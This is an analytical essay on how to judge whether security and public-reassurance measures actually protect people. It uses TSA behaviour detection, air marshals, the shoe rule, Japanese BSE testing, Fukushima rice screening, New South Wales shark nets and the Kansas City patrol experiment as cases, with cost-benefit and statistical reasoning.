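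Even a flawless evaluation would have counted outcomes that differed from the harm SPOT was supposed to prevent. Someone carrying drugs or a forged passport has reason to be nervous at a checkpoint. Finding him may be useful police work, but it is weak evidence that SPOT can find terrorists. The JASON study also criticised substituting one for the other.

A small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country shows how much the comparison group matters. Passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely than randomly chosen passengers to face further questioning by security officials. But the two groups also looked different, and when the researchers matched the comparison passengers on physical attributes in a second phase, the difference in questioning disappeared. They concluded that the first result was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

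GAO recommended that TSA limit funding for behaviour detection until it could produce scientifically valid evidence. DHS rejected this, partly because it disagreed with the auditors' analysis of the behavioural signs. TSA officials agreed, however, that some of the signs were subjective and said they were working on better definitions. Of the 25 officers the auditors interviewed, 21 also agreed that some signs were subjective. TSA had a plan to measure the programme's performance but expected to need three years before it could report on effectiveness.

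According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), Congress passed a law in March 2015 that withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency reported its evidence. TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and in 2017 gave GAO 178 sources to support them. GAO found that 175 of the sources contained no valid evidence for the specific signs and that the other three supported only eight of the 36. TSA ended the stand-alone programme in fiscal year 2017 and moved about 2,660 officers into ordinary screening, which also helped it handle rising passenger numbers. Officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for the earlier cuts to the programme.

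Most passengers probably never noticed SPOT's officers, so SPOT is better described as an untested measure than as a reassurance measure. It still continued for a decade without good evidence.

### Years without an attack

The most direct outcome comparison would count attacks with and without a measure, but attacks on American aircraft are too rare for this to work. Officials sometimes cite the absence of attacks instead. The Federal Air Marshal Service puts armed officers on selected flights. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that the service's officials cited the absence of hijackings of American carriers since 2002 as evidence of deterrence, but had nothing specific to link it to the marshals.

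A calculation known as the rule of three shows how little a quiet period proves. Suppose that the probability of an attack is the same every year, *p*, and that one year's result does not affect the next. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest attack rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, set that chance at 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

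*p ≈ 3/n*

If something has not happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. The 15 or so years without a hijacking that officials cited in 2017 are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 3/15, or 20 percent a year, which is one hijacking every five years. (The exact equation gives 18 percent.) Ruling out a rate above 1 percent a year would take about 300 years without a hijacking, and neither the attackers nor the security could change in that time.

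The rule also doesn't explain why a period was quiet. Stewart and Mueller point out in their 2008 paper, *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, that hijackings killed nobody within the United States in the years before 2001 either. The country had 33 air marshals at the time, compared with thousands afterwards.

Comparing periods with and without a measure does not help much when attacks are this rare. If a measure halved the attack rate from one every ten years to one every twenty, a century without it would produce ten attacks on average, and a century with it would produce five. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

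### Covert tests

Covert tests make up for the shortage of real attacks by staging them. Authorised testers try to take a weapon or an imitation bomb through a checkpoint without the screeners knowing it is a test. According to TSA officials, the agency runs about 12,000 such tests a year. The rule of three becomes useful with that many trials. By this rule, a checkpoint that caught all of 300 planted items would probably miss no more than about 1 percent of similar items.

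Test results depend on who does the testing. In fiscal year 2015 TSA hired a contractor to repeat its local staff's tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests than in the local ones, so GAO concluded that the official pass rates were probably too high. Local screeners may have recognised the testers or heard that a test was coming. In April 2016 TSA responded by sending out testers from headquarters, whose results it could compare with the local ones. TSA's records of its covert tests of bomb-sniffing dogs contained duplicates and errors and left out an unknown number of tests.

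Screeners can appear much more effective in announced tests than in covert ones. In 2015 nearly 95 percent of screeners passed every part of their annual proficiency review at the first attempt. In the same fiscal year, TSA's own inspectors ran covert tests and found weaknesses in both checkpoint and baggage screening. Screeners may work more carefully when they know an examiner is watching than they do at the end of a long shift.

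Other official figures measure activity rather than protection. TSA reported that in fiscal year 2015 it checked 100 percent of passenger records, more than 816 million, against its watch lists, but it had no way to measure how often the check missed someone who was on a list. The air marshals had a score for how well they met their flight coverage targets, but it did not measure whether covering a flight made it safer.

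TSA classifies the covert test results, so outside analysts have to guess how often screening would stop an attack. In *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, Stewart and Mueller (2018) assumed that checkpoint screening would disrupt 30 percent of bombing attempts. They also cited one published estimate of about 50 percent, another of 75 to 85 percent, and earlier covert tests in which checkpoints "often failed" to detect hidden explosives.

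Even a full set of test results would cover only the kinds of attack the testers tried. Real attackers may be less skilled than the testers, or may think of something the testers did not. Most importantly, a tester always goes through with the attempt. A checkpoint that misses half of the planted weapons may still protect passengers well if a 50% chance of arrest deters would-be attackers.

### Measuring deterrence

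Deterrence is the main argument for the air marshals, who cost about $800 million in fiscal year 2015. When GAO reviewed six aviation security measures in 2017, TSA had some data on how well four of them detected or disrupted threats. It had no such data for the other two, behaviour detection and the air marshals, and no data on whether any of the six deterred attacks. TSA officials said deterrence was hard to model and measure. The auditors agreed but thought TSA could still try to measure it.

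The auditors described several ways to measure deterrence. One is to use proxies, measurable quantities closely tied to the outcome. Another is to run simulations in which testers play would-be attackers and decide whether and how to proceed. Researchers at a university centre funded by DHS suggested letting covert testers choose how to attack, so that TSA could see which measures they preferred to avoid. Such exercises could show which measures look forbidding, but they rely on government employees to predict what terrorists would do.

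Intelligence about real attackers avoids that problem but is scarce. TSA officials pointed to a 2014 article in an al-Qaeda online magazine that advised attackers to avoid airports with a particular security measure. This is better evidence than a year without attacks, because it shows that the measure changed what someone was advising attackers to do. But an attacker who avoids one airport may go to another, or to a train station. A measure that merely moves an attack protects the country as a whole only if the attack does less harm in the new place.

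Mueller takes this argument further in an article for the Cato Institute. He reasons that if airport security were deterring large numbers of terrorists, many of them would have attacked restaurants, offices or sporting events instead, where there is little to stop them. Yet Islamist terrorists had killed about six people a year in the United States since the September 11 attacks. He concludes that there were probably few attackers to deter. This is a sensible check on large claims about deterrence, but it assumes that most deterred attackers would look for another target. Some may care only about aircraft, and the police may catch others before they act.

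The current entry for GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) describes TSA's work from 2018 to 2021 on "threat shifting", meaning how adversaries respond to the security measures they perceive. The work covered checkpoint screening, baggage screening and air marshals, and looked at features such as how visible and predictable a measure is. In 2021 DHS also studied whether anyone could measure the deterrent effect of dogs that screen passengers. TSA officials said they had used the findings in deciding about new measures, including a possible requirement to screen aviation workers.

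GAO closed the recommendation on deterrence as implemented. It also closed a second one, on comparing costs and effectiveness across measures, after TSA added both considerations to its planning process. In *Federal Air Marshal Service*, GAO's statement to Congress, Sherman (2024) confirmed that the deterrence studies had met the first recommendation, but gave no estimate of how many attacks the marshals deter. That recommendation had asked TSA only to "explore and pursue methods", so its closure means that TSA did the work, not that the marshals passed a test of effectiveness. The marshals' budget was $735 million in fiscal year 2023, and they requested $843 million for 2025.

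### Break-even analysis

A government that cannot estimate the chance of an attack can turn the question round and ask how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, start from this formula:

*net benefit = attack probability × loss from an attack × risk reduction − cost of the measure*

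Setting the net benefit at zero gives the break-even rate:

*break-even attack probability = cost ÷ (loss × risk reduction)*

The analysis covers one scenario, in which terrorists seize an airliner and crash it into a building, as on September 11. It puts the loss at $50 billion, with a plausible range of $10 billion to $100 billion. Before boarding, terrorists must get past 11 layers of security, from intelligence work to the checkpoint. Each layer has an assumed 10 percent chance of stopping them, so 31 percent of plots get through (0.9 multiplied by itself 11 times). On board, passengers have a 5 percent chance of foiling the attack, the crew 10 percent, other police officers who happen to be aboard 1 percent, and the hardened cockpit door 75 percent. That leaves about 6.6 percent of plots for any further measure to stop.

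Stewart and Mueller assume that air marshals always succeed if they are present, and that they would be on 10 percent of the flights that terrorists attack. The marshals therefore stop a tenth of the remaining 6.6 percent, or about 0.7 percent of all plots, which the authors round up to 1 percent. The service costs the government and the airlines $1.2 billion a year, including the seats that airlines have to give up. The break-even rate is:

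*$1.2 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 0.01) = 2.4 attacks a year*

The federal programme that lets pilots volunteer to carry guns in the cockpit is much more cost-effective. The authors assume that armed pilots would be on 25 percent of flights and stop about 2 percent of all plots, at a cost of $22 million a year. The programme would break even at about one attack every 50 years. A secondary barrier, which protects the cockpit when the main door is open, costs even less and stops more plots in their model.

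The 2008 paper compares hardened cockpit doors with air marshals by the cost of saving a life, while the 2013 paper treats the doors as part of the background. The 2008 paper assumes that without the new security, an attack like September 11 would happen every ten years and kill 3,000 people, an average of 300 a year. The doors cost $40 million a year and reduce the risk by 16.67 percent, saving 50 lives a year at $800,000 each. The marshals cost $900 million a year and reduce the risk by 1.67 percent, saving five lives a year at $180 million each. American regulators typically accept a maximum cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved.

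These figures also give break-even rates. If $10 million is the most worth spending to save a life, the doors have to save four lives a year to justify their cost. If they are 16.67 percent effective, they break even when attacks would otherwise kill 24 people a year, which is equivalent to one attack on the scale of September 11 every 125 years. By the same calculation, the marshals break even at 1.8 such attacks a year.

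| Measure | Paper | Cost per year | Risk reduction | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | 2008 | $40 million | 16.67% | One every 125 years |
| Air marshals | 2008 | $900 million | 1.67% | 1.8 a year |
| Air marshals | 2013 | $1.2 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |
| Armed pilots | 2013 | $22 million | 2% | About one every 50 years |
| Secondary cockpit barriers | 2013 | $13.5 million | 5% | About one every 200 years |

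Based on these numbers, Stewart and Mueller propose installing secondary barriers, doubling the budget for armed pilots and cutting the air marshals by 75 percent. The package would stop 5.8 percent of plots. Keeping all the marshals would raise this to 5.9 percent and cost another $900 million a year.

### Disputed assumptions

The effectiveness figures are the weak point, since almost all of them are judgements. The 2008 paper gets its 16.67 percent by assuming that security before boarding stops half of all attacks and dividing the other half equally between doors, marshals, and passengers and crew. Nobody measured that split. TSA's own modelling tool also used expert opinion to rate behaviour detection, because there were no data.

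Stewart and Mueller test their conclusions by varying the figures. In the 2008 paper, the cockpit doors are worthwhile if they reduce the risk by at least 1.33 percent, so the case for them holds even if individual estimates are well off. Air marshals would have to reduce the risk by 30 percent. Even if marshals were the only effective security measure and flew on a tenth of flights, they would cost $30 million per life saved.

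Their case against the marshals is weaker than the figure of 2.4 attacks a year suggests. They describe these as attacks that would "otherwise" succeed, but the 1 percent risk reduction is a share of all plots, including the 93 percent that other security would stop, so the 2.4 must be a count of all plots too. An analyst who counts only the attacks that would get past all other security should credit the marshals with stopping a tenth of them. The break-even rate is then $1.2 billion ÷ ($50 billion × 0.1), or 0.24 a year, about one attack every four years.

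Fifteen years without an attack are consistent with an attack rate of up to about 20 percent a year, which is just below the rate at which air marshals would break even. But if an attack would cost $100 billion, the break-even rate drops to 12 percent a year, which is consistent with the record. And if marshals deter attackers, there would be more attacks without them than the record shows. The ranking of the measures does not change, since armed pilots, on the same basis, would break even at less than one attack every 500 years.

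Some risk analysts object to assigning probabilities to terrorism because terrorists adapt to whatever security they find. Stewart and Mueller reply that many terrorists are poor planners who make mistakes and are slow to learn. They also acknowledge that their multiplication assumes the layers work independently, which may not be true. For example, passengers might hesitate to tackle a hijacker if they expect a marshal to do it, so adding marshals could weaken another layer.

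Another dispute is over how cautious a government should be. The formula treats a 1 percent chance of losing $50 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $500 million, but many people would pay more than $500 million to avoid the catastrophe. In earlier work that Stewart and Mueller cite, a very risk-averse decision-maker had a 48 percent chance of preferring to keep the marshals even with an attack probability of 1 percent a year. Stewart and Mueller consider that extreme caution, which few if any other government agencies show.

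The formula also leaves out reassurance value. If there were one serious plot a year, the marshals' protective value in the 2013 model would be $500 million, which is $700 million less than they cost. About 650 million people a year then passed through checkpoints at the airports that used SPOT, so the marshals would break even if each of those people valued the reassurance at a little over a dollar. Stewart and Mueller doubt that the benefit is large, because passengers hardly ever see the marshals, but they leave the question for further research.

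A security measure can fail a break-even test and still reduce risk. The 2018 paper applies the same approach to bombs carried by passengers, assuming a 15 percent chance of an attempt each year and a loss of $25 billion. Checkpoint screening reduces the risk by 3.5 percentage points, more than any other security measure in the model, but returns only 15 cents of benefit per dollar spent. Behaviour detection returns five cents and air marshals two. On these figures, the checkpoint is poor value for money, but it is not theatre, because it would stop some bombs. The result for behaviour detection depends largely on the assumption that it has a 1 percent chance of disrupting an attack, the rate used for any measure whose contribution is considered negligible.

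### The shoe rule

For years critics cited the rule that passengers take off their shoes at American checkpoints as a standard example of security theatre. The rule responded to a real attack in December 2001, when a man tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami with a bomb in his shoe before passengers and crew overpowered him. There was very little public evidence on whether removing shoes made a later attempt less likely to succeed.

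Stewart and Mueller supported the critics. Many European countries did not make passengers remove their shoes, and Stewart and Mueller concluded that requiring it made essentially no difference to overall risk in their model. But they did not test any shoes or scanners, and the published checks on the model do not vary the shoe rule alone. The closest check halves the effectiveness of the entire checkpoint, which lowers the share of bombings that security disrupts from 93.1 to 91.6 percent. The drop is only 1.5 percentage points because many other layers remain, but it raises an attacker's chance of success by more than a fifth, from 6.9 to 8.4 percent.

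Counting attacks could not show whether TSA's rule that passengers remove their shoes prevented bombings. Members of TSA's PreCheck scheme for low-risk travellers, which began in 2011, kept their shoes on while other passengers took theirs off, but there were no shoe bombings in either group to compare. A comparison would also be biased, because TSA had chosen the PreCheck passengers for being unlikely to attack.

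TSA stopped requiring ordinary passengers to remove their shoes in July 2025. In November 2025, a classified inspector general's report reportedly found that some walk-through scanners could not screen shoes. If so, the rule had some protective value at checkpoints with those scanners, because X-raying shoes with the bags gave screeners a chance to find items the scanners would miss.

Whether the rule was worth keeping depends on how well the X-ray operators detected shoe bombs, how many attackers would try to use them, and how much harm the delay caused, including the road deaths of travellers who drove to avoid it. The reported finding does not establish that the rule was worthwhile. Critics reasonably complained that the public had seen no evidence for the rule. But many also claimed that it did nothing, and they needed evidence for that too, such as covert tests of the same scanners with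 shoes on and off.

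## Programmes kept for public confidence and what they achieved

Shoe bombings are so rare that nobody could count how many the shoe rule prevented. Diseased cattle, contaminated rice and burglaries are easier to count, and governments have run large programmes against all three partly to make people feel safe. Governments have also used shark nets partly for this reason, although shark bites are nearly as hard to study as terrorism.

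Japanese has separate words for the two things such programmes can provide. *Anzen* is safety, meaning that the danger is actually low, and *anshin* is peace of mind, which often includes trust in whoever is responsible.

### Testing every animal at the slaughterhouse

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spreads among cattle through feed containing the remains of infected animals. People who eat infected tissue can develop a fatal human form. Japan confirmed its first case of BSE in September 2001, and on 18 October its slaughterhouses began testing all cattle, regardless of age. The government wanted to allay public concern and revive beef sales, according to a trade-press report, eFeedLink's *Japan drops mandatory blanket testing for BSE* (2005).

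The government introduced two less visible measures in the same month. It banned meat-and-bone meal, the feed that spreads the disease, and made slaughterhouses remove and burn the parts of the animal where prions collect, mainly the brain, the spinal cord and the end of the small intestine. These parts hold 99.4 percent of an infected animal's prions, according to a European estimate quoted in *Food Safety Risk Assessment Related to Measures Against Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy (BSE)* (2005) by the Food Safety Commission, which advises the Japanese government on food risks.

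The test was unlikely to detect infection in young cattle, because inspectors sample the brainstem and the infection reaches the brain late. In a British experiment, researchers fed infected brain to four-month-old calves. They found infectivity in the small intestine 6 to 18 months later, but in the brain and spinal cord only after 32 months, when the animals were three years old. The experiment was small, and two Japanese animals tested positive at 21 and 23 months old. But those two carried only 1/500 to 1/1,000 as many prions as the other Japanese cases, close to the test's detection limit.

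By March 2005 Japan had tested about 4.27 million slaughtered cattle and found 12 with BSE, none aged 20 months or less. Cattle that young made up about 12 percent of those slaughtered, or roughly 500,000 of the animals tested. By the rule of three, the true rate of detectable infection among them was probably below 1 in 170,000, though the tests cannot show how common infections too slight to detect were.

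The Commission's experts estimated what would happen if slaughterhouses stopped testing cattle under 21 months. They expected at most 0.4 to 1.7 infected animals of that age to reach slaughter each year. If the test could not detect those animals, dropping it would change nothing. If it could detect some, European data implied that testing would catch 0.008 to 0.036 infected animals under three years old each year, or one every 28 to 125 years. Japan's own data, in which two of the 12 cases were young, implied 0.3 to 1.5 a year. Both estimates would be lower for animals aged 20 months or less.

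An infected animal that went undetected would carry few prions, and slaughterhouses would still remove its brain and spinal cord. The experts assumed that scraps of spinal cord would remain on 20 percent of carcasses, and on 2 percent after washing. They concluded that exempting young cattle would add a risk no higher than "very low".

Testing older cattle had more protective value. The report estimates that an adult animal with symptoms carried about 8,000 doses, each with a 50 percent chance of infecting a calf that swallowed it. Even if slaughterhouses removed the listed parts perfectly, the remaining 0.6 percent of the infectivity would come to about 48 doses. People are harder to infect than calves, but keeping meat from such an animal out of shops was clearly worthwhile. The programme as a whole therefore protected people as well as reassuring them, although extending it to young cattle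 added little protection.

Some members of the expert committee resisted the change. Dr Yamanouchi objected that the committee's interim report had not recommended exempting any age group, because the science did not support a cut-off. He and a colleague, Dr Yokoyama, also suspected that the proposal was linked to reopening Japan to American beef, but the health ministry denied this. The final report recorded the criticisms that it might be more reasonable to wait until the government had confirmed that the other protections worked, and that without tests on young cattle nobody would have data about them.

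The critics had a point about the other protections. In December 2004, 72 percent of slaughterhouses still practised pithing, in which a worker pushes a rod into a stunned animal's head to destroy nerve tissue and prevent kicking. Pithing can spread brain and spinal tissue into the meat, and the ministry had set no date for ending it. Iwate Prefecture's *BSEスクリーニング検査対象月齢の見直しについて* (2013) dates the compulsory ban on pithing to April 2009. For more than seven years, Japan tested calves in which it had never found the disease while permitting a practice that could contaminate beef from infected adults.

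Tests on cattle that had died on farms also lagged, becoming compulsory everywhere for animals of 24 months or more only in April 2004. By January 2005 they had found three cases among 138,912 dead cattle, or one in about 46,000, compared with one in about 356,000 at the slaughterhouse. According to the Commission's report, the late start made it difficult to tell how much BSE the country had. But testing these cattle does little for *anshin*, because shoppers do not eat them.

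### Why the prefectures went on testing

From August 2005, Japanese national law required tests only on cattle aged 21 months or more, but the prefectures (regional governments) kept testing all cattle. eFeedLink reported that all local authorities had decided to do so to reassure consumers. The national government subsidised tests of the younger cattle until July 2008. According to Iwate's chronology, every local authority kept testing after the subsidy ended.

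The prefectures kept paying for tests on young cattle for eight years after the Commission's assessment of May 2005 found that the tests added little protection. For most of that time they had no national subsidy for testing the youngest animals. This is consistent with paying for reassurance, but some prefectures may have doubted the assessment, as members of the committee did. Before completing it, the Commission held public meetings in all 47 prefectures, where people who favoured testing every animal cited scientific uncertainty as well as fear and the likely effect on beef sales.

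By 2013 it was harder to argue from uncertainty. The youngest animal in which Japan found BSE was born in January 2002, according to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, and the country had found no cases since 2009. In *Consideration of risk variations in Japan derived from the proposed revisions* (2013), the Food Safety Commission of Japan judged that the risk to people would be negligible if slaughterhouses tested only cattle over 48 months old. In the month that report was published, the World Organisation for Animal Health, which classifies countries by BSE risk, moved Japan into its safest category.

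Kumamoto Prefecture's *BSE（牛海綿状脳症）全頭検査の見直しについて* (2013) gives three reasons for ending its voluntary tests: beef would remain safe, the prefecture believed that consumers, farmers and traders now understood this, and the national ministries had asked every prefecture to stop at the same time. The last reason suggests why none had stopped earlier. A prefecture that stopped alone would have been selling the only untested beef in Japan, and shoppers might have avoided it even if they knew that the test added nothing. Each prefecture therefore had a commercial reason to keep testing while the others did, and stopping together removed that reason.

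Both the rules and the practice changed on 1 July 2013. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare counted 90,807 tests in June and 18,447 in July, a fall of 80 percent. By then slaughterhouses had carried out 14,355,588 tests since October 2001. The initial screening gave 171 positive results, and 21 of these led to a diagnosis of BSE, about one for every 684,000 animals tested.

Aichi Prefecture's *牛の BSE 全頭検査の見直しについて* explains that feed rules and the removal of risky parts keep beef safe, and that testing is meant to check that the feed rules work. This is a sensible reason to test some older cattle, but a worried shopper in 2001 would have taken the test to mean that someone had checked the beef she was buying.

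How much *anshin* the tests produced is less clear than how many infected cattle they found. The prefectures' persistence shows that officials expected shoppers to notice if testing stopped, but not that continued testing made shoppers calmer. Eight more years of testing young cattle may even have kept some people worried, since a government that insists on testing an animal implies that eating it untested is dangerous.

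### Every bag of rice in Fukushima

Testing young cattle was of doubtful benefit from the beginning. Fukushima's rice tests, by contrast, began when some of the rice was contaminated and continued after none was.

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011 spread radioactive caesium over farmland. Officials tested samples of that year's rice harvest, but farm cooperatives later found rice with up to 1,270 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram, more than double the provisional limit of 500. Yoshihisa Godo writes that such cases were few, but that the news shocked consumers and made them doubt that the agriculture ministry and Fukushima prefecture could monitor rice properly. To ease their anxiety, the prefecture banned shipments from the three municipalities concerned and began emergency tests.

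From the 2012 harvest, the prefecture tested every bag. A news report on India Environment Portal describes the first day, when inspectors in Nihonmatsu passed 14 30-kilogram bags through a machine that took about ten seconds per bag. All were below 11 becquerels per kilogram, the lowest level the machine could measure. The government was about to cut the limit to 100 becquerels per kilogram. Takayuki Anzai, a farmer, said that he did not expect consumers to feel safe immediately, but that growers had to demonstrate "scientifically proven safety and security", which is probably a translation of *anzen* and *anshin*.

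The Ministry of the Environment publishes the results by harvest. The last column below divides the number of tests by the number of failures.

| Harvest | Samples or bags tested | Over the limit | Tests for each one over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2011 | 26,464 | 592 (2.2%) | 45 |
| 2012 | about 10.37 million | 84 (0.0008%) | 123,000 |
| 2013 | about 11.04 million | 28 (0.0003%) | 394,000 |
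| 2014 | about 11.02 million | 2 (0.00002%) | 5.5 million |
| 2023, to 9 January | about 80,000 | 0 | – |

The fall between 2011 and 2012 was probably less steep than it looks, because some of the 2011 tests followed discoveries of contaminated rice and targeted places likely to fail. The later figures are easier to interpret because they cover entire harvests. In 2012, 84 bags failed, or about 2.5 tonnes out of more than 300,000 tonnes of rice. Two bags failed in 2014, and none failed from 2015.

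Testing was only one reason for the improvement. Farmers took steps to stop their crops absorbing caesium, and the authorities restricted planting in and around the evacuated areas. The machines could not make rice cleaner, so they protected people directly only by catching bags over the limit, 114 of them between 2012 and 2014. The table doesn't show how much harm this prevented, because that depends on how far over the limit each bag was. The machines may also have protected people indirectly. Farmers who knew that every bag would be checked had a strong reason to treat their fields properly, and officials could see from the results whether the treatments were working.

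These indirect benefits also shrank as clean harvests accumulated, but the work did not. At ten seconds a bag, 11 million bags take about 30,000 hours of machine time, and someone has to load and unload each one. The prefecture put in roughly the same effort in 2014, when it found two bags, as in 2012, when it found 84. The programme began with a good case that it protected people and gradually became a reassurance measure, though neither its official purpose nor the inspectors' daily work changed.

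Fukushima Prefecture switched from testing every bag of rice to testing samples, starting with the fiscal 2020 harvest. It kept testing every bag in places the government had once evacuated, which it lists as 12 municipalities. According to the Ministry of the Environment, no rice exceeded the limit from fiscal 2015 through the end of 2023. The prefecture had therefore seen five full harvests without a failure before the change.

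Sampling can miss rare contaminated bags that testing every bag would catch. If two bags in 11 million were over the limit, as in 2014, 80,000 tests on randomly chosen bags would have less than a 2 percent chance of finding either. They would, however, find contamination on a larger scale, such as from a field that a farmer had stopped treating. That is the more serious danger, and a shopper who understands this has little reason to want every bag tested. But officials were also using sampling in 2011, when they missed contaminated rice and consumers lost confidence in them. Eight years of testing every bag gave the prefecture a record it could cite when it returned to sampling, and this may be the best argument for having continued beyond 2014.

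Fukushima also ended complete testing of its rice more gradually than the cattle-testing prefectures ended theirs. It ended testing first in areas where the public had least cause for concern and kept it in those with the worst reputation, such as the former evacuation zones.

### Shark nets in New South Wales

Officials who manage Australian beaches have far less evidence than officials in Japan, who could look at millions of test results before they gave up a popular measure.

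The shark nets off New South Wales beaches hang some way offshore, and sharks can swim around them. They work by entangling some of the sharks that pass, and the NSW Government's *NSW Shark Management Strategy and Shark Program Review* (2022) describes newer equipment as an alternative to gear that catches and kills. Swimmers who think the nets close off the beach have more confidence in them than the design supports. After a fatal attack in 2025, Steven Pearce, who runs the state's surf lifesaving organisation, said that nets "don't provide a full netted safety guarantee".

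New South Wales had nets at 51 beaches between Newcastle and Wollongong each summer, according to the NSW Government's *NSW shark mitigation this summer*. It also had 305 SMART drumlines (baited buoys that send an alert when a shark takes the bait), 37 stations that pick up signals from tagged sharks, and drone patrols at 50 beaches. Inside Local Government's *NSW Govt releases shark net plan* puts the cost of the whole programme at A$21.5 million for 2024–25 but does not give a separate figure for the nets.

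The most relevant comparison covers 196 unprovoked incidents between sharks and people in Australia. *Trial to remove shark nets from three Sydney and Central Coast beaches*, a news report archived by News Sniffer, quotes a researcher, Le Busque, as saying that the study had found no difference between netted and un-netted beaches since the 2000s. This is evidence against a large benefit from nets today, but weaker evidence against a small one. The netted beaches were not chosen at random, and if they attract more swimmers than the others, nets could prevent bites without producing a difference between the two groups. Drones and drumlines, which now operate at both kinds of beach, may also provide some of the protection that nets once provided alone. That would make the nets redundant now, but it would not mean they had never worked.

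The harm to other animals is easier to count. Particle.news' *NSW Halts Shark Net Removal Trial After Fatal Long Reef Attack*, an automated news summary, cites the state's 2024–25 annual report as listing 223 animals caught in the nets. Only 24 were sharks of the targeted species, and 74 of the 223 animals came out alive. Four dolphins and seven turtles died. The figures need checking against the annual report, but they suggest that nets mostly catch animals that pose little threat to swimmers.

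The state made cautious changes for the 2024–25 season. It removed the nets a month early, on 31 March, because turtles become more active in April, and asked contractors to inspect them every second day in March instead of every third. In *Summer’s shark management approach announced*, the NSW Government also promised to consult local councils about removing nets altogether.

In August 2025 the Central Coast, Northern Beaches and Waverley councils each agreed to leave one beach without a shark net from 1 September 2025 to 31 March 2026. The campaign group Humane World for Animals welcomed the votes in a press release, *Councils vote YES to shark nets removal trial* (2025), which said the councils had long wanted to remove nets from all their beaches.

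The councils could learn little from the trial about whether nets prevent bites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a netted beach has one bite every 20 summers on average and that removing the net doubles the rate. Three beaches would then average 0.15 bites a summer with nets and 0.3 without. The chance of a summer with no bites would be 86 percent with nets and 74 percent without. A summer with no bites would be the most likely result either way, and a single bite would not prove much either. The councils could, however, have learned how residents felt about swimming without a net. Le Busque made a similar point when she called the trial an opportunity to build awareness and demonstrate other methods.

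In early September a large shark killed a surfer, Mercury Psillakis, at Long Reef on Sydney's northern beaches. The trial removal of shark nets at three beaches had not begun, and the premier, Chris Minns, paused it, saying that the right thing to do was to wait for an investigation into the death. The Daily Aus' *NSW Govt pauses trial removal of shark nets at three beaches* reported that Long Reef had no net but that neighbouring Dee Why did. Coast Community News' *Shark net removal trial canned for this year* reported that nets had gone in six days earlier in the area where he died. The two accounts are compatible if the second refers to the wider area.

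On either account, nobody had removed a net, so the death was not evidence that removing one is dangerous. If anything, it showed that a shark can kill someone close to a netted beach. Still, a premier would understandably hesitate. If he had gone ahead and a shark had then bitten a swimmer at one of the three beaches, people would have blamed him regardless of the statistics. He did not run that risk over dolphins caught in nets or over a net that did nothing. Adam Crouch, an opposition politician who had supported the trial, did not change his view of it, and said that beaches can be extremely dangerous "whether a beach is netted or not".

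The pause was sensible if the investigation could have uncovered something relevant to nets, such as a change in where sharks were feeding. Otherwise it mainly served public confidence. The pause shows a weakness in using trials to end reassurance measures against rare dangers. An alarming event can stop a trial at any time, but one summer without such an event is too short to show that the measure can safely end.

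### Police patrols in Kansas City

There is little evidence on whether shark nets and cattle tests reassured the public, because no study of them compares how afraid people were with and without the measure. An experiment with police patrols in Kansas City, Missouri, made that comparison more than fifty years ago.

When *The Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1974) was published, American police departments were spending about $2 billion a year on uniformed patrols. In its preface, Kansas City's police chief wrote that patrols rested on two widely accepted but unproven ideas, that the sight of police deters criminals and that it makes the public less afraid. Some of his officers already admitted that patrolling was probably less effective at preventing crime than at making citizens feel secure.

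The experiment covered 15 police beats with about 148,000 residents. The researchers matched the beats into five groups of three by crime, calls to the police, ethnic mix, income and how often residents moved. Within each group, one beat kept its usual single patrol car, another had two to three times the usual level of patrol, and in the third, officers stopped patrolling and entered only when called. The experiment ran from October 1972 to September 1973, after a false start in July when the department had too few officers and some ignored the rules.

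To measure crime, the researchers used police records and also asked residents about crimes against them, since victims often do not report crimes. They surveyed about 1,200 households before the experiment and again at the end. Half of the people in the second survey had also answered the first. To measure fear, the researchers asked respondents how safe the neighbourhood was and how likely they were to suffer a robbery, assault, rape, burglary or car theft.

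| Outcome | Comparisons between patrol levels | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes that victims described in surveys | 69 | 0 |
| Crimes in police records | 51 | 1 |
| Arrests | 27 | 0 |
| Residents' fear of crime | 60 | 5 |
| Precautions by residents, such as locks and staying in | 84 | 11 |
| All outcomes in the study | 648 | 40 |

The researchers counted a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5 percent of the time. Chance alone would make about 32 of the 648 comparisons significant, close to the 40 that the researchers found. They concluded that changing the level of patrol had no important effect on crime or fear. The one significant difference in police records was in minor sex offences, which patrol cars would be unlikely to prevent.

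The results for fear are slightly more favourable to patrols than this conclusion suggests. In four of the five significant comparisons, fear rose more, or fell less, in the beats that had lost their patrols, as would be expected if the sight of police calms people. The answers concerned violent crimes, which frighten people most. All of these differences came from people who answered both surveys, and the new respondents' answers did not confirm them. Kelling and colleagues dismissed the pattern for this reason, but asking the same people twice is usually a better way to detect a small change, so a slight calming effect remains possible. The results for locks, dogs, weapons and staying indoors do not support such an effect, because in six of the 11 differences, the change was larger in the beats where patrols had stayed the same.

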